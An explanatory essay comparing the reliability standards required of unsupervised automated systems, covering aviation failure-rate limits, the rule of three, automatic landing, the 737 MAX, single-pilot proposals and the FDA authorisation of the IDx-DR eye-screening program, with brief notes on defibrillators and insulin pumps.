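# How much reliability society demanded before letting autonomous systems operate unsupervised

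## What running unsupervised means and how reliability is counted

An automated system runs unsupervised when no one is assigned to watch it and catch its errors in time. Several kinds of machine now work this way, or close to it. Airliners have control systems so critical that pilots could not recover if they failed completely. A computer program screens people with diabetes for eye disease without needing a doctor to look at the photographs. Robotaxis and some heavy trucks drive on public roads with nobody at the wheel. For each system, someone had to set an acceptance threshold, the level of performance or evidence at which it may operate.

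Comparing those thresholds directly is close to meaningless, because they count different events, divide them by different amounts of use, and assume that different people are standing by. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, allows a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems about once in a billion flight hours, according to its *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The eye-screening program missed roughly one case in eight (25 of 198) in its main trial, as Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), and the US medical regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), authorised it to work alone. Taken at face value, these figures would make the program more than a hundred million times less reliable than the airplane.

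### Who is standing by

The usual vocabulary for unsupervised operation comes from cars. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, defines levels of driving automation by the roles that the human user, the driving system and the rest of the vehicle must play, and hardly at all by how clever the machine is.

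At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time and be ready to take over with or without warning, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. The driver is responsible for finding errors. At Level 3, the system does all the driving, and the human becomes what Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* lists as a "fallback-ready user", who takes over when the car requests it. Between requests, the system runs unsupervised, so any error it doesn't detect goes uncorrected.

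Beyond that, no person is in the loop, although someone may still respond to requests for help. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* distinguishes between cars you must drive when prompted in order to maintain safety and cars you must drive only in order to reach your destination. If the worst result of ignoring a prompt is that the car parks on the shoulder short of its destination, safety doesn't depend on the human.

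An ordinary airliner autopilot is a poor precedent for letting a machine run alone, because it works under supervision. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) leaves responsibility for the aircraft's path with the pilots at all times, and treats the pilot flying as in control whether the automation is on or off. Under the FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), the other pilot, called the "pilot monitoring", watches the state of the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations and steps in if necessary.

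An automated insulin pump is a harder case because nobody approves each dose, but for now the wearer is best thought of as on call. A sensor reads the wearer's glucose, an algorithm works out a dose, and the pump delivers it. The review *Closed-loop therapy* puts the interval between adjustments at five to ten minutes. Most such pumps are "hybrid", meaning the wearer still has to announce meals. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) describes the order in which these devices can take over tasks from the wearer, starting with low glucose, then high glucose, then meals, then exercise and illness. Even after all of these, the wearer still has to deal with equipment failure. PMLive reported that in December 2025 the FDA cleared a controller, DBLG2, that corrects for meals the wearer never announced, though possibly with looser glucose control. Close Concerns' *mylife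 and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature* describes a European approval in January 2026 for a mode that needs no carbohydrate counting and no manual meal doses. Makers call this "fully closed-loop", but Lal and colleagues point out that some people reserve the term for systems with no human involvement, even in oversight.

Whether a robotaxi with no driver on board runs unsupervised depends on what the people in the control room do. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere can tell a stuck vehicle where to go, but the vehicle still does its own driving. In remote driving, the distant person does all the driving, so SAE doesn't count it as automated driving. A robotaxi that uses only remote assistance, and can bring itself to a safe stop if no one replies,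 relies on no person for safety.

A developer has to prove different things depending on how the system is supervised. Aurora, an American company that builds a driving system for heavy trucks, keeps separate safety arguments for trucks with and without an operator in the cab. According to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), the argument for supervised trucks relies on how the company hires and trains its operators and on whether they can control the vehicle. Those claims cannot support the argument for trucks with no operator.

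AI agents, which use software tools and accounts to carry out multi-step tasks, have no fixed place in this scheme. Depending on a setting, the same agent can ask its user to approve every command, stop only when it gets stuck, or work through the night while the user sleeps.

Human supervision can also be weaker in practice than on paper. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) warns manufacturers about complacency, where people check a machine less often because they have stopped suspecting it, and about users who lose track of the patient's state once their own role turns passive. A person who clicks "approve" two hundred times in a row is nominally monitoring the machine but not really checking it. In aviation, the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error, so if a warning is recognisable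 and the workload bearable, the safety analysis may assume that the pilots will take the corrective action. That may be the best anyone can do, but it means that some of the calculated reliability depends on the crew.

### What goes into a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, which is the amount of use, measured in flight hours, miles, patients or tasks. For aircraft, the FAA takes the number of times a given failure is predicted to occur over the whole life of every airplane of a type and divides it by the total hours those airplanes will fly. Engineers calculate this rate before the type enters service, whereas the one-in-eight figure for the eye program comes from counting what happened to real patients.

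The numerators also count different things. The FAA uses "failure" to mean that some part no longer functions as intended. It calls a mistake in the design or the requirements an "error", which may cause failures but isn't one, and it deals with errors in complex systems largely through a disciplined development process. The eye trial counted every missed case, whatever the reason. This difference matters a good deal for any system that learned its behaviour from data, because such a system can misjudge a scene while every component works exactly as built.

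Severity is how bad the result is. The FAA sorts failures into five classes, from no safety effect through minor, major and hazardous to catastrophic, which means two or more deaths and usually the loss of the airplane. The classes differ partly in how much the crew can still do. A minor failure requires actions well within the pilots' abilities. In a hazardous one, they may be too overloaded to do their tasks properly. A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing is normally catastrophic. The one-in-a-billion limit therefore applies where human supervision can no longer help, which makes it more relevant to unsupervised machines than the autopilot is. Severity also matters in judging the eye program, which caught 37 of the 38 patients whose disease threatened their sight.

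Finally, a rate holds only inside a system's operating domain, meaning the places, conditions and tasks it is approved for. Aurora planned for its trucks to drive themselves in 2025, by day and night, on public roads in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona with speed limits from 25 to 75 miles per hour. Its software blocks autonomous driving elsewhere. If the weather gets too bad, the truck is supposed to pull over and wait. The eye program's domain is adults of 22 or older who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of this eye disease, and the trial's figures don't apply to anyone else.

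### Why the rates don't compare

The miss rate depends on which patients are counted. The 25 missed patients were one in eight of those who had the disease, but about one in 33 of all 819 patients whose results the investigators could fully analyse. Both figures are correct. The first is more useful to a patient who is ill and wants to know how likely the program is to detect the disease, and the second to a clinic planning its year.

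A car's crash rate per mile is easy to convert to a rate per hour, but harder to compare with the FAA's limit for aircraft of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A car that averages 30 miles per hour and crashes once in a million miles crashes about once in 33,000 hours, but those crashes may include scraped bumpers. The FAA's limit also applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, and an airliner has many of them, so one in a billion isn't the chance of losing the airplane.

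What can be compared, at least roughly, is harm over a period of use:

$$\text{serious harms per year} = \text{uses per year} \times \text{failures per use} \times \text{share of failures that do serious harm}$$

If a fleet flies ten million hours a year and one particular catastrophic failure occurs at exactly the maximum allowed rate, that failure should happen about once a century. Now suppose that AI agents carry out a million tasks a day, fail at one in a thousand, and do serious damage in one of every ten thousand failures. They would cause a serious incident every ten days while getting 99.9% of their tasks right. (These inputs are invented.) Usually, nobody has measured the share of failures that do serious damage.

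### What a clean record proves

A record with no failures, which is common, does not show that the failure rate is zero. Surgeons tended to assume that it did for keyhole operations in the 1990s. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, responded with what is now known as the rule of three, which he credits to the Canadian statistician Hanley.

Let $p$ be the chance of failure in one trial, and suppose that $n$ trials are independent and share the same $p$. The chance of getting through all of them without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The larger $p$ is, the less likely a clean record becomes, so look for the value at which a clean record would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

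$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, and therefore

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ trials with no failure, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For twenty operations without a disaster, the upper limit is 15%. The exact equation gives 14%, so the shortcut is decent even for small numbers. Eypasch applied the shortcut to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations, none of which had reported a major blood-vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. The upper limit on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the series. The true risk may have been far lower, but the small series had too few operations to show it.

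For use measured continuously in hours or miles rather than in separate trials, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of $3/T$ on the failure rate after $T$ units of use without a failure. Showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours this way would take three billion hours without a failure, which is why aviation's number has to come from analysis. The bound also partly depends on the assumption that future cases will be like past ones, so a surgeon who operates on twenty easy patients has learned little about the hard ones.

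When some failures do occur, the corresponding tool is a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation in the sample. Abràmoff and colleagues estimated the eye program's sensitivity, the share of true cases that it detects, at 87.2%, with a 95% interval from 81.8% to 91.2%. That range is equivalent to missing between about one in eleven true cases and nearly one in five. The 95% means that if they reran the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The interval accounts only for chance, not for the effect of using the program in a clinic with worse cameras or different patients.

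Engineers often express reliability in "nines". A system that works 99% of the time has two nines, one that works 99.9% of the time has three, and each further nine cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten. By the rule of three, each further nine also requires ten times as much evidence, so two nines take 300 trials without a failure and three take 3,000. The eye program doesn't quite have one nine, while the FAA's limit for catastrophic failures amounts to nine nines per flight hour, or eight per ten-hour flight. A count of nines is meaningless without a unit, and it can be very misleading for work done in steps. If each step of a hundred-step task succeeds 99% of the time, and any error ruins the result, the whole task succeeds about 37% of the time. With three nines per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. A system that detects and corrects its own errors will do better.

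### Four standards

Aviation regulators set a maximum failure rate for each degree of harm, with lower rates for worse harm. Medical regulators look for accuracy above thresholds they discussed with the developer before the trial. Robotaxis are compared with the human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers under comparable conditions. Developers of driverless trucks rely on a safety case, which Aurora describes as a logical, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment.

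The four disagree about whether a machine must outperform the humans it replaces, and by how much, or must meet a number set without reference to them. They also disagree about whether safety at the rates that matter can be proved by miles driven or by counts of disengagements, the moments in testing when control passes from the system to a human driver. A good average may hide the long tail, the many situations that are each very rare but together are not. Another open question is whether the proof must be complete before release, or whether a system can earn permission in stages while already operating among the public.

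## Aviation sets a maximum failure rate for each degree of harm

Aviation regulators begin with the harm a failure would do and work back to how often they can tolerate it. For large airliners, the FAA sets these limits, which fall by a factor of a hundred at each step from minor to catastrophic:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average rate |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
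| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually the loss of the airplane | About 1 in 1 billion flight hours |

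The figure for minor failures is only a reference, and manufacturers don't have to calculate anything to meet it.

The best argument for fixed limits is that much of what these systems do has no human equivalent. In many modern airliners, computers pass the pilots' commands to the control surfaces. If all those computers fail, the pilots have no way to take over, so it makes little sense to ask whether the computers are safer than a person. Regulators can still decide how rare such a failure has to be, and they can do so before anyone builds the airplane, so engineers know from the start how much redundancy they need.

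Setting a limit for each failure also means that a safety gain in one system can't make up for a danger in another. Suppose a new airliner's navigation system prevents ten accidents for every one that its new rudder control causes. A regulator who looked only at the overall accident rate might approve both, but under the FAA's scheme the rudder control has to meet its own limit.

The steepness of the scale also makes sense. A hazardous failure might kill one passenger and a catastrophic one a few hundred, so permitting catastrophic failures only a hundredth as often keeps the expected deaths from each kind roughly equal.

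### Where one in a billion comes from

The maximum rate for catastrophic failures rests on rough estimates. British regulators worked out most of it in the 1960s for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. According to the FAA, they took the rate of severe accidents to be about one in a million flight hours and estimated that airplane systems caused about a tenth of them. Severe accidents caused by systems should therefore happen less than once in ten million flight hours.

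Showing that all the catastrophic failures together stayed below that total turned out to be onerous. The regulators therefore assumed that an airliner has no more than 100 such failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour}$$

The limit was derived from the accident record of airliners with human pilots, so it depends more on human performance than it appears to. The one-tenth share of accidents attributed to aircraft systems was a rough estimate, and the figure of 100 catastrophic failure conditions per airliner was a round number that saved work. An airliner with 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the total failure rate originally allowed.

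The FAA also describes a failure this rare as one that nobody expects to occur in the whole operational life of all airplanes of a type. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 airplanes, a plausible number, and each flies for 60,000 hours. At one in a billion per flight hour, a particular catastrophic failure has about a 6% chance of happening, which roughly fits the description. A hundred different failures, each that likely, would together cause about six disasters, though presumably most failure conditions are well under the limit.

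The FAA accepts a calculated failure rate up to three times the limit, because data on component failures are rarely precise, and it can reject a design that meets the limit if experience indicates that the failure can happen. It doesn't treat the limit as a goal for the accident rate. It has kept the Concorde values because airliners designed this way have had an acceptable safety record. That record is a good defence of the method as a whole, though it is little help in judging whether one in a billion is the right number.

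### Calculating a rate nobody can observe

Since test flights can't confirm so low a rate, manufacturers must show by analysis that they meet the limit. They first list each system's functions and work out what would happen if the system stopped performing one or performed it wrongly. They then classify each failure by the harm it could cause. For the worst classes, engineers often draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the disaster and works down through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it to parts whose failure rates are known.

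Take an invented control system with two channels, either of which can fly the airplane. If each channel fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is

$$10^{-5} \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-10}$$

This failure rate is one tenth of the limit. Engineers can calculate it without waiting for a double failure because they only need to know how often one channel fails, which they can learn in a laboratory or from airplanes already in service.

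The multiplication is wrong if one event can disable both channels. Suppose one channel failure in a thousand also disables the other, perhaps because they share a power supply. The rate of double failures rises to about two in a hundred million hours, twenty times the limit, and independent failures account for almost none of them. The FAA wants manufacturers to look for common causes such as leaking fluids, local fires, a sensor that supplies several systems, and mistakes by designers or mechanics.

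Redundancy also protects less if a channel can fail without anyone noticing. If the second channel is a standby that mechanics test every 1,000 hours, there is about a 1% chance just before a test that it has already failed. The chance of losing both channels in the next hour is then one in ten million, a hundred times the limit.

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) acknowledged that earlier US rules did not prevent the agency from certifying an airplane in which a hidden failure plus one more failure would cause a catastrophe. An advisory group had recommended consistent requirements in 2010, and European regulators adopted them in 2020. Since September 2024, American manufacturers have also had to eliminate hidden failures where practical and limit the rest. For example, if the chance that a hidden failure is present is one in a thousand, the remaining protection may fail no more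 than about once in a million hours.

Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely it is. A manufacturer who calculates that a part breaks once in a trillion hours still needs a second part, or some other way to contain the damage. The main exception is for failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree won't happen, and the FAA doesn't accept probabilities as evidence for this. The single-failure rule may well do more for safety than the billion-hour figure, because it works even when someone has badly underestimated a tiny probability.

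This arithmetic doesn't work for software, because programs don't wear out. If a program contains a mistake, the same conditions will produce the same wrong output every time, and three computers running identical programs will all produce it together. The FAA also accepts that engineers can't test every possible state of a complex system.

The agency relies on the development process instead, and expects more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. For software, developers usually follow DO-178C, a standard from the American aviation body RTCA. It has five levels, from A, for software that could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives, and level D, for minor effects, has 26. Developers must write down what the software should do, trace the code to those requirements and test it against them. At level A, they must also show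 that their tests exercised every condition in every decision, and that each condition could change the decision's result on its own.

The standard states that reaching one of these levels doesn't imply a failure probability. So when a manufacturer calculates that a computerised system will fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours, the calculation covers only the hardware. For the software, regulators rely on the belief that careful development leaves few dangerous mistakes. The long service record of airliners supports that belief, at least for software whose designers could specify in advance what it should do.

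### Landing in fog

When British engineers developed automatic landing, they had to prove that failures would be very rare. In thick fog, pilots can't see the runway in time to land by eye, and close to the ground they have very little time to correct an autopilot error.

The work grew out of the Second World War, when British bombers sometimes returned to find every base fogged in, and crews died. The government formed the Blind Landing Experimental Unit soon afterwards. Radio beams at the time could guide an aircraft down to about 200 feet, where the pilot had to see the runway or give up the landing. The unit laid a cable along each side of a runway for sideways guidance, developed a radio altimeter that could detect height differences of two feet, and demonstrated a complete system in July 1950. American officials preferred to give pilots better instruments and leave them in control,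 but changed their minds after testing the British system in an airliner in 1961.

The British target was no more than one accident in ten million landings. A rate per landing makes sense because all the danger falls within a short part of the flight. The FAA still doesn't let manufacturers make such a risk look smaller by averaging it over a long flight. If they design an airplane to land in very low visibility, their calculation should usually assume that it will meet those conditions, even though fog is rare.

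In December 1962, the aviation minister told Parliament that the system had made more than 10,000 safe landings (Hansard, 1962). By the rule of three, that many landings without an accident showed only that the accident rate was below about 3 in 10,000, a limit 3,000 times the target. Trial landings alone could have shown that the system met the target only after 30 million without an accident.

Redundancy covered part of the gap. The Trident, a British airliner, had three landing channels with no common elements, so the system could detect a fault in one, shut it off and continue the landing. At first the system also disconnected when nothing was wrong, so engineers had to make it more tolerant of small disagreements between channels.

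An airplane can land in the wrong place even when all its equipment works, because of a gust or a slightly inaccurate radio beam. The airplane, its controls and the weather interact in ways too complex to capture in one formula, so engineers simulate many landings under varying conditions. Under the current European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) rule, *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration*, manufacturers check these simulations with test flights. They must show that the airplane is unlikely to touch down outside set limits, both when conditions vary as expected and when one of them is at its worst. In the United States, the FAA's guidance *AC 20-191* provides a wind model for these simulations.

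This is a sensible way to get evidence about rare events from a few flights, but it depends on the simulator being accurate. Test flights can show that the simulator matches reality in fairly ordinary conditions, though they provide less evidence about the unusual combinations of conditions that cause accidents.

The Trident made its first automatic landing with passengers in June 1965, and by 1980 the fleet had made more than 50,000 in service. According to the magazine Airways, the system often got the flare wrong, the last-second raising of the nose that softens the touchdown. The hard landings led to metal fatigue in the spars of many of the jets, which was discovered only in the 1970s. The reliability target wasn't designed to catch this problem, because a count of accidents per landing would not have shown the damage accumulating.

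### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the most serious modern test of this standard, and it exposed a weakness in the step before the failure-rate calculations. A new control function called MCAS moved the tailplane to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The airplane had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings repeatedly activated MCAS on two airliners, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

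Boeing had classed a mistaken activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure, two classes below catastrophic. A major failure may occur as often as once in 100,000 hours, and the ban on catastrophic single failures doesn't cover it. Under this classification, MCAS could therefore rely on one sensor.

Boeing based that classification on the assumption that the pilots would notice the tailplane moving, recognise a type of fault they already knew how to handle, and counter it within seconds. Its simulator tests reproduced the unwanted movement but not the sensor fault that caused it. On the real flights, the false reading also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, and MCAS activated again after the pilots had countered it.

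If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the permitted rate would have been 10,000 times lower and a design that depended on one sensor would have been unacceptable. The FAA calls the classification of failures "necessarily qualitative". The choice of numerical limit can therefore depend on someone's judgement about how a startled crew will behave, and even a very careful fault tree analysis may not make up for an error in that judgement.

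Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, to activate only once for each event, and never to push the nose down so hard that the pilots couldn't counter it with the control column. A 2020 law on aircraft certification called for manufacturers to clearly document certain failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them, and the FAA issued guidance in 2024 to implement this. Under the guidance, manufacturers should check that crews will recognise a warning and can reasonably be expected to act on it in time. They should also consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, and shouldn't use pilots as a substitute for sound design.

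These are improvements, but the analysis may still treat a correct pilot response as certain once the manufacturer has made a good case for expecting it.

The revised rule on hidden failures came out at the same time, but the FAA had asked advisers to work on these safety assessments in the 1990s, well before the 737 MAX existed.

### Where aviation still keeps pilots

When airlines and manufacturers ask to remove a pilot, European regulators use a different test, based on a comparison with people. The new arrangement has to be as safe as the existing one with two pilots.

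Manufacturers have proposed that on long flights one pilot could fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed this idea for EASA in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, using earlier research, interviews, a large survey and two sets of simulator experiments. They concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

Rutten and colleagues put the probability of sudden and complete incapacitation at around one in a million for pilots aged 55 to 65. If that is a rate per flight hour, a lone pilot would fail about a thousand times as often as the limit for catastrophic failures allows. The second pilot is the backup, and one difficulty in removing that pilot is noticing when the remaining one becomes ill. In one simulation study, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to notice. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors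 aren't yet as good at this, particularly when a pilot is only partly impaired. A colleague can see someone sweating or entering commands that make no sense, and can ask what is wrong.

The second pilot also catches mistakes. In one simulated emergency, the pilot flying alone chose the wrong diversion airport. The crew corrected the choice only after the sleeping pilot returned and the two worked through it together. An aircraft system could check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found no technical substitute for the full range of checks a second pilot provides.

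Waking the other pilot doesn't immediately restore a crew of two, because people can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking. The experimental procedure barred the woken pilot from acting or joining in decisions for 15 minutes, and most participants in one experiment found this hard to obey. A captain who wakes up to an emergency is unlikely to wait. The proposal would also leave one pilot alone for 150 minutes, but healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks on average.

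The study doesn't show that flying with one pilot awake would be less safe, but the burden of proof was on the people who wanted the change, and they hadn't met it. Manufacturers gave the researchers few details of the planned cockpit systems, so the researchers couldn't assess how well they would help. In the simulator, crews dealt with an engine fire equally well after an interrupted rest period, although the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began.

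EASA reached a similar conclusion about flying large airliners with only one pilot on board. According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025), the agency wants more research and new technology before it can recommend going ahead. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, goes further and argues that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety. It has an interest in protecting pilots' jobs, but EASA's own study supports much of its case about present cockpits.

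Yet EASA has also approved a system that can land an airplane when nobody aboard can fly it. A passenger can activate Garmin's Autoland, first certified in May 2020, by pressing a button, or it can activate itself if the pilot is incapacitated. It then chooses an airport, informs air traffic control and lands. It is available on light airplanes and small business aircraft. Daleo reported in *Emergency Autoland Certified for PC-12 Pro* (2026) that EASA and the FAA had certified it on another single-engine turboprop that September.

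The two positions are consistent because the alternatives are so different. An airliner with a lone pilot would replace one that has two healthy pilots, while emergency autoland takes over from a passenger who has probably never landed an airplane. It also runs only when something has already gone wrong. For protective systems on airliners, the FAA considers the probability of the emergency together with the probability that the protection fails. By the same reasoning, if pilots on single-pilot flights became incapacitated once in a million hours and autoland failed one time in a hundred, the two would coincide once in 100 million hours. A failure rate of one in a hundred would be intolerable in a system that landed every flight, but here it would still prevent nearly all the crashes. (Both rates are invented.)

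The system has hardly any record of real use to check that reasoning against. More than 2,500 aircraft now carry it, according to Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, but it has only one recorded activation in a real emergency. On 20 December 2025, it landed a twin-engine King Air near Denver with two pilots and no passengers on board, as ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) reported. heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* describes a rapid loss of cabin pressure, after which the pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system engaged. The airplane was fit to fly on to Oklahoma City the next day, according to Thurber (2025), in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*.

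One success in one attempt is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%, by the exact equation behind the rule of three. That attempt was not quite the emergency regulators had in mind, since two conscious pilots were at the controls. Regulators had no data from real emergencies when they certified the system in 2020.

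## Medical devices must meet accuracy thresholds fixed before the trial

A screening program makes mistakes often enough for researchers to count them. Unlike aviation regulators, medical regulators can therefore get a direct measurement, before approval, of how often a machine is wrong about the kind of people it will serve.

Regulators approve one narrow use at a time because a program's accuracy also depends on the patients, the camera and the person using the camera. The claim that a program "detects eye disease" is too vague to test, but a trial can refute a claim that it detects one stage of one disease, in adults with diabetes who have never had that diagnosis, from photographs taken with one model of camera. Having to set the pass mark before the trial prevents the developer from choosing one that the results happen to meet. When regulators weigh benefit against risk, they can also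 consider patients who would otherwise not be tested, which a fixed limit on errors would not allow.

### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR, the eye-screening program that missed one case in eight, checks for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. A clinic worker takes two photographs of each eye. If the program detects more than mild disease, it recommends seeing an eye specialist. If not, it recommends another test later.

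The company behind it, IDx, enrolled 900 people at 10 American primary care sites between January and July 2017. None had symptoms or an earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye operated the cameras after four hours of training. Abràmoff and colleagues compared the program's results with a much better examination of the same people. Certified photographers took stereo images covering more than twice as much of the retina, and added a scan that can detect swelling. Three expert readers in Wisconsin then graded the photographs by majority vote, without knowing the program's results.

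IDx paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was a director and shareholder of the company. As a safeguard, an outside contractor locked the software before the first patient enrolled and denied the company access to it until the data were final.

The thresholds were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, the share of healthy people whom the program correctly clears. The published results were 87.2% and 90.7%. The FDA's decision summary, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, also gives the results as simple proportions, 87.4% (173 of 198 people with the disease) and 89.5% (556 of 621 people without it). The published results came from a statistical model, which corrected the specificity for a change in recruitment. Partway through the trial, the investigators had begun to seek out people with high blood sugar to be sure of finding enough cases.

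The trial was easier to pass than the thresholds suggest, because it only had to show that sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%. The higher thresholds were the performance levels the investigators used to plan the trial's size. Specificity cleared its threshold, since the bottom of its 95% interval was 88.3%. The bottom of the interval for sensitivity was 81.8%, so the true value could well be under 85%. By a rough calculation, if the program really detects 87.2% of cases, a trial would need about 900 diseased patients, instead of 198, to raise the bottom of the interval to 85%.

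The investigators also had to leave out 73 of the 892 people who completed the procedures. Forty lacked a full expert grading. If the experts had contradicted the program on all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. The other 33 had photographs too poor for the program to analyze, and ten of them had the disease. Under the FDA's labelling, clinics should retest or refer such patients, so a missing result shouldn't falsely reassure anyone.

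Here is what these error rates mean for every 1,000 people who get a result:

| | Mix of patients in the trial | Ordinary patients | If one in ten had the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 242 | 194 | 100 |
| Found | 211 | 169 | 87 |
| Missed | 31 | 25 | 13 |
| Referred without having it | 79 | 75 | 84 |
| Correctly cleared | 679 | 731 | 816 |
| Share of referred patients who have it | 73% | 69% | 51% |

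The first column scales up the trial's raw counts. The second applies the published accuracy to the 500 participants the investigators had not sought out for high blood sugar, 97 of whom had the disease. The third is hypothetical. The program is equally accurate in the second and third columns, but nearly half of its referrals in the third are unnecessary.

### Why the FDA accepted one missed case in eight

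The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, 89 days after the company applied. The agency tolerated missed cases mainly because retinopathy usually gets worse slowly, so later screenings give more chances to find it.

That argument is sound because the disease progresses between screenings to a stage that is easier to see. In the main trial, the program caught everyone whose retinopathy had reached the moderately severe grades. A patient whom the program misses today would probably be missed again tomorrow, because its errors aren't random. In a separate study, IDx put 24 people through the whole procedure ten times each, with different operators and cameras, and 23 got the same answer every time. If the errors were independent, two tests would miss fewer than 2% of cases.

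The program did less well with swelling at the centre of the retina, which can threaten sight before the rest of the retina looks bad. It flagged 16 of the 19 people whose scans showed this swelling. When the experts counted scans as well as photographs, the program caught 47 of the 51 people with sight-threatening disease, a slightly lower rate than the 37 of 38 it caught when they used photographs alone.

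False referrals worried the FDA less. A patient referred by mistake has an eye examination, which doctors recommend every year for people with diabetes anyway, and the specialist finds nothing to treat. The mistake wastes time, causes some anxiety and lengthens the queue for patients who do need treatment.

Eye doctors also missed many cases. In earlier studies that used the same grading standard, doctors who examined patients directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. The comparison with the program is loose because those studies involved different patients and the trial didn't test the program against doctors. A bigger problem was that about half of patients didn't see an eye doctor every year, according to an FDA official cited in Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*.

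If half of all patients see a doctor who finds 73% of cases, doctors find about 37% of all cases. A program with 87% sensitivity would find more if at least 42% of patients took the test. That seems a low bar for a test that patients can take during an ordinary clinic visit. In a randomised trial among young people with diabetes, everyone offered AI screening on the spot completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of those whom clinics referred elsewhere, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*.

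The same program would be harder to justify where people already do the job well. England invites people with diabetes for screening, and about 83% attended in 2017–18. Its human graders must detect more than 85% of the cases that need referral. Replacing them with a program that detects 87% would gain little for patients, although it might save money. So the benefit that justified IDx-DR came largely from gaps in American eye care.

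### When a mistake does harm at once

An automated defibrillator reads the heart rhythm of someone who has collapsed and decides whether to allow a shock. Its errors cannot be excused on the grounds that the disease progresses slowly. A bystander may have to press the button, but usually cannot check the decision.

The performance goals that the American Heart Association recommended for defibrillators in 1997 are stricter about shocking a normal rhythm than about missing a dangerous one. A shock to a normally beating heart can itself cause a cardiac arrest, and bystanders may attach the device to people who have only fainted. If the device misses a rhythm that needs a shock, the patient loses precious time, but rescuers continue chest compressions and the device checks again a couple of minutes later. Eye screening has the opposite priorities, because a missed case may lead to loss of sight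 while a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary appointment.

Automated insulin delivery systems can only partly correct a dosing error. Each dose is small, and the algorithm can cut the next one when the wearer's glucose starts to fall, but it can't remove insulin already in the body. If a faulty sensor keeps reading too high, doses that each look reasonable can add up to a dangerous overdose within hours.

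Sensitivity and specificity are poor measures for an automated insulin pump. Researchers need to follow wearers for weeks or months and count how often their glucose goes dangerously high or low. Even then, a trial may provide little evidence about the rarest and worst events. If 100 people wear a pump for three months without one severe low, that is 25 years of use in total, but by the rule of three the rate could still be as high as one severe low in about eight years of use. Someone who will wear a pump for life would want a lower risk than that. The evidence also has to include an analysis of what happens when sensors, pumps and radio links fail, much as it does for aircraft.

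### Later systems and other populations

At least two more autonomous eye-screening systems have followed IDx-DR, which its maker now sells as LumineticsCore. EyeArt, cleared in 2020, had a sensitivity of 95.5% in its trial. It can report sight-threatening disease separately and takes under a minute, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Autonomous diabetic retinopathy screening system*. AEYE-DS works with a handheld camera. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA Clears AI Device for Portable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, its maker reported a sensitivity of 92% to 93%, a specificity of 89% to 94% and a result for more than 99% of patients.

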